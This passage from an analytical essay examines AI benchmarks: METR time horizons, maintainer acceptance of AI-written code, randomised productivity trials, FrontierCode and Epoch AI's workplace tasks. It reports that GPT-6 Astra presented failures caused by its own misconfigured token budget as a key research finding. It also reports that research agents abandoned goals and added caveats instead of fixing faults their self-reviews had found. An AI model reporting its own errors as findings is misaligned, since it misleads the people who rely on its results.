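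The measured ratios are therefore evidence against the simplest half-life model, but they don't settle the shape of the true curve. METR also tried a Weibull curve, which generalises Ord's model by letting the failure rate rise or fall with task length. It predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the logistic curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that, on a collection of mathematical programming problems, exponential decay and METR's logistic curve ranked the models in nearly the same way and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude.

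### The 50% bar and the missing 99% horizon

The choice of curve matters much more at high success rates. For GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of 2 minutes, while the logistic curve, with the slope calculated above, gives 29 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it doesn't have the data to check one.

METR's Thomas Kwa, in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each length band. TH1.1 has only 228 tasks across all lengths. With 30 tasks in a band, an agent that succeeds 97% of the time would pass all of them in 40% of tests ($0.97^{30}$) and look perfect. With 300 tasks, that would happen about once in 9,000 tests. The tasks have to be diverse because a narrow set could leave out the kind of task that the agent fails in use.

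Measuring a 99% horizon would also require that almost none of the tasks be faulty. If 2% of them are impossible or have a wrong answer key, no agent can score above 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero. Few benchmarks meet that standard, and nearly half of τ-bench's airline tasks had errors.

After METR reported a horizon of about 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that a graph based on it doesn't address reliability, the main weakness of generative AI. He also disputed that Mythos had "broken" the graph by solving nearly all the tasks, since there was still plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%.

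METR agrees with part of this. Kwa writes that a model's 50% horizon doesn't mean people can delegate shorter tasks to it, because some work needs a success rate of 98% or more before it is worth automating. METR replies on the pace of progress that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so it expects the same at higher success rates. That is reasonable, but the 80% figures support it only weakly, because the same two-parameter curve produces both horizons. An improvement on hard tasks can also lower the estimated 80% horizon by changing the curve's slope.

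Marcus is right that METR's task suite still has room to measure horizons at the 80% threshold. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours, well within the suite's range. Marcus also attributes much of the recent progress to code interpreters, checks and scaffolds rather than to larger models. METR found no benefit from Claude Code or Codex over its simpler scaffolds, but it didn't test how much any scaffold adds to a bare model.

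### Does human time measure difficulty?

A deeper objection is that the time a person needs for a task may be a poor guide to how hard it is for an AI. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praised the care that went into METR's tasks but said the premise that human time measures difficulty for an AI was flawed. One task they admired was to write code that matches payments across currencies and time zones without processing any twice. Its specification runs to 3,000 words, and the recorded human time is 23 hours 37 minutes.

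On METR's own tasks, the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI fairly well overall. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which models solved it, then compared the estimates with human times. The logarithm of human time accounted for 81% of the variation in difficulty. But METR's tasks range from seconds to more than a day, and a correlation over such a wide range can be strong even if human time predicts difficulty poorly within parts of it.

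Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, found one. In October 2026 they reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs with a more flexible formula:

$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1 - p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the ability of AI $j$, and $f$ converts the time a task takes a human into its difficulty. METR's method requires $f$ to be a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it curve but not decrease, and found that it was close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. This means that for an AI, a 30-minute task in this suite is hardly more difficult than a 2-minute one.

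An AI's 50% horizon is the task length at which the right-hand side of the formula equals zero. Where $f$ is flat, a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both tenfold increases look the same size on METR's graph.

The flexible curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than a straight line on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used. Most of the gain came from AIs of the GPT-4 generation, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest AIs, so the finding matters more for interpreting past progress than for recent estimates. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that $f$ could turn flat or steep again for tasks longer than those in the suite, and that a method that assumes a straight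 line wouldn't detect the change.

They also rescaled their ability estimates $\alpha_j$ to fit METR's graph, and the result matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$), more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR's graph may therefore be a better measure of the AIs' relative abilities than of their abilities in minutes.

### Messy tasks and other kinds of work

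In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's tasks are too artificial to show whether AI could soon replace knowledge workers. Much of his evidence is METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. A program can grade every task, which leaves little room for open-ended goals or value judgments. No task involves working with or against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish a single mistake.

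Kwa and colleagues tested whether such differences matter. They rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as scarce resources or mistakes that can't be undone. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of similar length, but they improved over time at about the same rate on both. This supports the trend within the suite, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary jobs, because even METR's messier tasks are tidier than much paid work.

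Training is another reason to expect the suite to overstate how well AI performs in real work. Kwa notes that developers can train models on any automatically graded task, and that they train extensively on tasks of this kind. To avoid the overestimate, METR would have to build tasks more realistic than the developers' own training tasks, which is hard.

Horizons also vary between kinds of work. When METR applied its method beyond its original tasks, it found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its screen, partly because models misread what was on it. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude, and warns that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do every two-hour intellectual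 task.

The measure hardly works in some domains, because task length barely predicts whether a model succeeds. METR found that human time was a poor predictor of AI success at understanding videos. OpenAI found no correlation between whether its models could do freelance software jobs and what those jobs paid, which should roughly reflect the hours involved. When success barely changes with task length, the curve is almost flat, so a small change in the results can shift the 50% time horizon by hours.

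### Few baseliners and noisy times

Witkin also objects that the human times come from an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of the METR researchers' peers. METR describes its baseliners as professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Kwa concedes that elite engineers would be faster and that different conventions for human times could shift the horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. METR also leaves out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length, though counting them would increase the estimated task lengths.

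In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times for every task were off in the same direction, by as much as times typically vary between people, horizons would move up or down by a factor of 2.3.

Random errors in the recorded task lengths inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest models. METR estimates that 80% of single baseliner attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. The tasks recorded as longest therefore probably include many that are really shorter, just as the highest scores in an exam include some lucky ones. To estimate the effect on horizons, METR added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise.

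Opus 4.6 shows how much several reasonable choices can change a single estimate.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Without publicly available tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Corrected for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Corrected for noise, with a Weibull curve | 6 h 49 min |
| Corrected for noise, without public tasks | 5 h 20 min |

Nearly all of the drop without public tasks came from a few machine-learning research tasks that suit Opus 4.6 unusually well. Such a drop would normally suggest that the model had seen the public tasks in training, but METR found no sign of that, and Anthropic said it hadn't trained on them. The noise correction is very uncertain, and METR can't rule out a true reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. All of these values lie inside METR's 95% confidence interval for the model, which according to Lee is 5 to 66 hours.

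### Beyond 16 hours

The interval is so lopsided because a suite can put an upper bound on the estimate of a model's horizon only if it includes tasks the model usually fails. TH1.1 has few tasks that hard, and none longer than 30 hours. In its February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated. When it added Mythos Preview in May, it put a warning on the graph that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

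Forecasters extrapolated from other tests to estimate time horizons longer than METR could check. Naam describes a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with each five-point gain on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. The writer Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Such estimates assume that the relationship between index scores and time horizons continues beyond METR's range.

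METR released longer tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new suite, TH2, and the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. MIT Technology Review described the added tasks as more open-ended and far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did less well where success is slow or costly to check, including on tasks that call for judgment. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

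Human completion times are harder to measure for longer tasks. Four human attempts at a 100-hour task would take ten weeks of full-time work, so a suite of such tasks has to rely more on estimates, which are noisier than measured times.

### Errors that shift the line and errors that bend it

Many of these problems threaten the level of the horizon more than its trend. If the horizon doubles every $D$ months, its logarithm rises in a straight line with the date $d$:

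$$\log_2 h(d) = a + \frac{d}{D}$$

Multiplying every horizon by a constant changes $a$ but not $D$. If agents could handle real tasks only a tenth as long as the benchmark suggests, they would reach any given length $D \log_2 10$ months later, or one year later with a doubling time of 3.6 months. A domain with horizons 40 to 100 times shorter would be 19 to 24 months behind if it improved at the same rate. METR found similar exponential trends in the other domains it examined.

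An error that grows with task length changes the slope of the trend line. If the true horizon is proportional to $h^{\gamma}$ instead of $h$, the doubling time becomes $D/\gamma$. For example, if METR's human times were accurate for one-minute tasks but twice too long for 16-hour tasks, with the error growing steadily in between, $\gamma$ would be about 0.9, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 4.0. The change is small because the twofold error is spread over almost ten doublings of task length. Kwa makes the same argument for the original graph, where task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

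Short-term trends are much more fragile. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, METR's highest estimates rose from about 3 hours to 12, doubling every three months. The noise correction makes little difference to models before Opus 4.5, but it cuts the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 38 minutes, which lengthens the doubling time over the same period to about four and a half months. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the example shows why an apparent acceleration at the longest time horizons needs more evidence than the long-run slope. Kwa reports a similar concern from his colleague Tom Cunningham, who pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

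Errors in the times for long tasks can also make the horizon's growth look too slow. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger baseliners, the recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than an average professional would need. ErnestScribbler says this is the only bias that could change the doubling time but can't be tested with the public data.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR (2026) moved from its original suite to TH1.1, the new estimates for individual models mostly stayed within the old confidence intervals, but the doubling time for models since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

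Finally, the gap between the benchmark and real work could grow over time. Training aimed at automatically graded tasks might do this, by improving benchmark results faster than anything else. If the gap doubled every year while the measured horizon doubled every 3.6 months, the horizon for real work would double about every 5.1 months:

$$\frac{1}{D'} = \frac{1}{3.6} - \frac{1}{12}$$

Naam argues that such a gap is already widening inside AI companies, although some of the horizons in the comparison are extrapolated rather than measured. Even a slight bend greatly changes long-range forecasts. In a model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, a single parameter sets how much faster each doubling is than the last. According to Kwa, changing that parameter can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

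## Open-source software: passing tests, being accepted and saving time

Open-source projects publish their code and take changes from outsiders. The maintainers, who run the project, read each proposed change and either merge it or ask for more work. Researchers can therefore measure, on the same kind of job, whether an agent's change passes the tests, whether the project would accept it, and whether using AI saves a developer time. METR has studied all three, and with models from early 2025, the results got worse at each step.

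### Working code that nobody could merge

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real issues from two large projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to complete each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. The model ran in a basic ReAct scaffold, on a machine with the project's software already installed, and couldn't see the tests it would have to pass.

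METR scored the work in two ways. Automatic scoring checked whether a change passed all the tests the human developer had written for the same issue. For holistic scoring, METR's staff judged by hand whether the project could merge the change without substantial extra work. The agent passed the tests in 38% of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 issues and found that none could be merged as it stood, including the four that had passed the tests.

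| Defect | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji made of several characters. Its function worked as well as the human-written one. But the agent ignored an existing function in the project that did part of the job, added needless checks, and provided inadequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person could fix these problems in 15 minutes.

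The estimated time to fix a change averaged 42 minutes across all 15 changes and 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests. The 26 minutes is about a third of the time the original developers had needed for the whole job. METR calls these estimates very rough. Its staff made them by comparing each change with the finished human version, and someone without that version would also have to find the faults.

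The result of zero out of 15 is not decisive, because only four of those changes bear on the gap between passing tests and being usable. Even if half of all passing changes were good enough to merge, there would be about a 1 in 16 chance that all four fell short. Both projects also have unusually high standards, and METR did little to tune the scaffold or the instructions.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of jobs averaging 1.3 hours, which is consistent with its 50% time horizon of about an hour on METR's own tasks. So METR's benchmark hadn't noticeably overstated the model's ability to write working code, but the model fell short on everything else a project requires.

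### What maintainers accept

METR (2026) then asked maintainers to review AI-written changes for issues in SWE-bench Verified, the best-known coding benchmark. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's 12 projects, reviewed 296 changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes came from Epoch AI's benchmark runs, which covered 95 issues from these projects.

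The maintainers knew that people had written some of the changes, but METR didn't tell them which. They reviewed each change as they normally would, with two exceptions. They couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks, so METR told them that the changes had passed a set of tests. Nobody had asked the agents to write tests, so METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing ones, which favoured the AI.

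Reviewers aren't perfectly consistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR treated this as the practical maximum and divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. If $t$ is the average test score and $m$ the average acceptance rate before adjustment, then

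$$t - m = 34.9 \qquad\qquad t - \frac{m}{0.68} = 24.2$$

which gives about 58% for $t$ and 23% for $m$. The maintainers accepted roughly four in ten of the AI changes that had passed the tests, compared with nearly seven in ten of the human ones.

METR's standard error understates the uncertainty in the adjusted gap because it leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%. That figure is based on only 47 human changes, so it has a margin of about 13 points either way. The gap would be 16 points at one end of that range and 30 at the other.

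Some rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere, or didn't fix the reported problem even though they passed the tests. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

The effect on the apparent trend is much harder to establish. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the test score. METR considers this only weak evidence that real usefulness is growing more slowly than benchmark scores.

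METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant being accepted by the maintainers. These horizons are imprecise because SWE-bench issues cover too narrow a range of lengths, and METR draws no conclusion about how fast the two horizons are growing.

### FrontierCode: a maintainer's judgment as a test

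Asking maintainers to read every change is slow, and they may judge the same change differently next time. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that records their judgment in advance. The benchmark comes from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and listed what a change must do before they would merge it.

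Some of the requirements are blockers, meaning that a maintainer wouldn't merge a change that failed them, while others affect only the change's quality. The grader runs ordinary tests. It also runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the fault. It checks that the change stays within set limits on files and size, and a language model judges qualities such as readability. If an agent solves the problem with different function names or error messages from those in the tests, another model adapts the tests to fit.

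One task is to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the new function for only the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. Users would see the same text either way, but if a developer later changed where warnings go, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer had classed this as a flaw that blocks acceptance, so the change scored zero.

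With $b_i$ equal to 1 if attempt $i$ clears every blocker and 0 otherwise, and $r_i$ its weighted share of all the requirements, the benchmark score over $N$ attempts is

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i\, r_i$$

Since $r_i$ is never more than 1, the share of changes that clear the blockers is at least as high as the score. So a score of 45% means that at least 45% of the changes would be mergeable by the benchmark's rules.

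Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, uses the same method with larger tasks, 55% more projects and 43% more blockers. Many of the new requirements concern thoroughness. For example, if the request mentions a bug and similar code contains the same bug, the agent should fix both.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
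| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 points |

The new version separates the models much more clearly, but the table doesn't show how much of that is due to stricter grading and how much to harder tasks. Kimi K3 solved 96% to 98% of the tasks in the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, where a solution only had to pass the tests.

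Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 49.1%, the highest of the five models compared in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 32.4%. Scores on this kind of test can now rise quickly, whatever the trend was among the 2025 models.

A fixed list of requirements applies the same standard to every model, but that standard may be stricter than the one real maintainers use. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged. Cognition's checks often found cases that the merged code had overlooked, and in one project an auditing agent found a security hole. Real maintainers accept imperfect changes, as they did when they merged this code.

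### A randomised trial that found a slowdown

Even an acceptable change is of little use to a developer who could have written it sooner without AI. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR tested whether AI saves developers time. Between February and June 2025, they studied 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. The projects were mature and averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

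The developers listed real issues they wanted to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Whether they could use AI on each issue was then decided at random. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers finished 246 issues, which took two hours on average, and recorded their own times, including any work that a reviewer asked for.

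Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, the developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

The raw averages differed by more, 34%, but the issues assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. The 19% figure corrects for that. The developers were fairly good at predicting which issues would take longer, with correlations of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times, but they misjudged AI's effect on their work.

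Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

- The developers expected too much from AI.
- They already knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the issues they knew best.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.
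- The AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that the developers had built up over the years.

Screen recordings show that developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they used AI, but they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it.

The evidence for ten other explanations was mixed or missing. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI, so they may have done more than the issue required. But those who reported doing so were slowed down less. Some found that work took less effort with AI, which might explain why they thought it was faster. The remaining six, including cheating, an unfamiliar editor and outdated models, looked unlikely. The trial was too small to test each explanation separately, so all of them are informed guesses.

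The developers were also hard to help. Becker and colleagues say their result is compatible with large time savings on new projects or in code the developer doesn't know.

### Why the second trial broke down

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. By February 2026, it had data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

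| Group | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

AI now appears to save time, although neither of the new estimates rules out zero effect. METR thinks the data are unreliable and probably understate the benefit.

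The design depends on developers being willing to do half their tasks without AI. By late 2025, more of them refused. Some declined to take part at all, which removed people with high hopes for AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

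An invented example shows how badly this can distort the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three. Over all ten, it saves

$$\frac{7 \times 5\% + 3 \times 60\%}{10} = 21.5\%$$

If the developer keeps the three best tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is 5%. Random assignment can't correct this, because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit.

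Two other problems affected the time comparison. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the hardest ones, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was. Others started an agent on one task and worked on something else while it ran, so they couldn't easily report how long either had taken.

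METR believes that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier. It bases this on conversations with participants, the raw results and the likely direction of the bias. In its progress report, METR wrote that the new data suggest "material acceleration". The update itself more cautiously describes the data as only very weak evidence for the size of the increase. That caution seems right, since the first trial showed how wrong developers can be about their own speed. Time saved may also be a poor measure of value, because some participants had switched to kinds of task that suit AI.

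Each redesign that METR is considering would fix one problem but leave or create another. If METR assigned developers, rather than individual tasks, to work with or without AI, developers couldn't hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part, and the estimate would be less precise. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from selecting them, but METR would then be studying work that the developers didn't choose. METR may also run shorter trials with higher pay, or analyse records of how people use agents.

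*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a separate analysis posted in March, adjusted the second trial's results for the missing tasks and developers and estimated a speedup of about 20%. The assumptions were chosen to favour a large effect, so this isn't a best guess.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review, cites company data from the analytics firm Faros AI, which tracked 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. In May 2026, Faros AI found that individual developers were still getting more done, but that time spent on reviews, bugs per developer and incidents per merged change had all grown several times faster than those gains. More code per developer would naturally bring more bugs per developer, but it doesn't explain more incidents per change. Nobody assigned AI to these teams at random, so something else may have caused part of the increase. Still,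 a tool that saves time for the person writing a change can create more work for the person reviewing it.

### Why the three measures move at different rates

A change only has to work to pass the tests, but it has to meet several requirements at once to be accepted. Suppose there are five requirements, including passing the tests, and an agent meets each with probability $q$, independently of the others. The test score is then $q$ and the acceptance rate is $q^5$.

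| Test score | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |

Ten more points on the tests add only five points of acceptance early on, but 26 later. So acceptance can lag for years and then catch up quickly, even if the model improves at a steady pace. Treating passing the tests as independent of other aspects of quality is a simplification, but in METR's small sample from 2025, poor documentation and formatting were about as common in changes that passed the tests as in those that failed.

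Models don't improve on all the requirements at once. Training on automatically graded tasks favours passing tests over writing clear documentation. In METR's maintainer study, the number of changes that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60 between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but acceptance stayed about the same, because many changes that would once have failed the tests now failed on code quality. Between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the number passing rose only to 63, and most of the improvement was in code quality.

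Time depends on the developer as well as the agent. Let $T$ be the time a developer would need without AI, $a$ the time spent on instructing the agent, waiting and reviewing, $p$ the share of changes that are usable as they stand, and $r$ the average time needed to repair the rest. Using the agent saves time if

$$a + (1-p)\,r < T$$

In METR's holistic study, $T$ was 78 minutes, $r$ was 42 minutes and $p$ was zero. A developer would still have saved time if $a$ was less than 36 minutes, so AI can save time even when no change is acceptable at first. But an agent saves no time if every change is perfect but takes as long to check as it would to write.

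The value of $T$ also varies widely between people, as METR's times for maintainers and contractors showed. The same agent, with the same test score and acceptance rate, could therefore slow down a maintainer but greatly help a newcomer.

### No chance to respond to review

Both of METR's reviews can be criticised for giving the agents only one attempt. The human changes in the comparison had already been through review and revision, whereas the agents' changes were first drafts. OpenAI points out that people wrote open-source issues for long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so the description, the tests and the merged code don't always match.

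METR accepts most of this and doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. It expects that better prompts and feedback would fix many of the faults. For example, a prompt could easily remind the agent to add documentation. FrontierCode partly addresses this by including the project's rules on testing and style in the prompt, but its agent also works alone, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes.

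However, the objection doesn't justify reading a SWE-bench score of 60% as if the agent could resolve 60% of real issues, as people usually do. SWE-bench also gives the agent one attempt at submitting a change. If the agent needs two rounds of comments to resolve that many issues, somebody has to write them, and maintainers' time is often scarce. Comments on style are quick to write, but a reviewer who has to discover that a change doesn't fix the bug, or breaks something elsewhere, has already done much of the work of resolving the issue.

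METR's first trial is the better answer because developers could correct the AI and ask again as often as they wanted, repair its code themselves or stop using it. Their recorded times included every round of review. In early 2025, they still took longer with AI than without it.

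## Work judged by the people who need it

Research plans, charts and client pitches don't come with tests, as changes to open-source projects do, so finding out whether they are good enough means asking someone who would otherwise have to produce them. Epoch AI has tried this with its own jobs.

### Epoch AI's own jobs

Researcher Anson Ho first proposed, in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, that people regularly try AI on their actual work tasks. The AI failed all of the tasks he gave it. By October 2026 Epoch had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that each model got roughly the context a new hire would, with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt and no human help.

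Epoch grades the results against rubrics that list what it would require of an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported hand-graded results for six models, including newer ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. No model met the employee standard on any task.

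| | Average on Epoch's work | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (October) | 65% | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (October) | 65% | 166 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 65% | close to Fable 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 82% | 174 |

The index in the last column combines many benchmarks. The 174 comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. In November the two leading models were roughly level on the index but 17 points apart on Epoch's work. If the tasks stayed the same between rounds, Anthropic's new model scored 17 points higher than its predecessor, while OpenAI's scored no higher than its own.

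Other tests of professional work put the same two models in the opposite order. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, counting partial credit. However, Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) also ranked Astra first, on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. So a buyer can't use any of these tests as a general ranking for "real work".

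### An experiment with too small a token budget

In one of the October tasks, GPT-6 Astra did most of the job but still got it wrong. It had to run a pilot experiment on other models, but it set their token budget too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

As an invented example, suppose 22 of 100 runs return nothing and 60 of the other 78 are right. Counting the blanks as wrong gives a score of 60%, although 77% of the finished runs are right. A careful researcher would have opened a few of the blank runs, raised the cap and started again. Astra's working experiment, data and write-up could all earn credit, but nobody could use its main conclusion.

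The November round found related faults in the research tasks. Models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which makes the other faults harder to fix because an agent that rates its first draft highly has little reason to revise it.

In a separate experiment, agents also stuck with poor first attempts. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on a study led from Princeton, describes agents working for six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents proposed directions that impressed the expert reviewers, then quickly dropped them on the basis of poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious targets within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. The papers' original authors rejected both results,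 scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. Neither agent had used half of its budget.

Those agents' own reviews, however, raised many of the problems that the experts later found, and in ten rounds on one paper the self-review never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, so better self-criticism would not be enough unless they also acted on it.

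The data center analysis in Epoch's test went better, with two Claude models reaching the level of a contractor, though not of an employee. The nature of the task may partly explain this result, since the leading models in October had also done best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. A contractor is also a useful comparison because, like the people METR hired, a contractor has the relevant skills but doesn't know the organisation well.

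### Designing tests and judging arguments

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included judgment tasks alongside the longer software tasks of its new suite. In one judgment task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review. In another judgment task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

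The first result doesn't show how far a design fell short of being useful. A design that needs one more day of work and a design based on a confused idea could both count as useless, even though they have very different implications for how soon models might do this job. Arguments are easier to score, but the scorers have to agree on what makes a good argument.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate research proposals, then let them discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. They kept only the 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers had a strong preference, and estimate that another researcher would agree with that preference 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so Fable 5 was probably worse than the researchers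 and may have been little better than guessing.

Models can be good at one kind of judgment and weak at another. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models produced better study designs than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

### A test built by bankers

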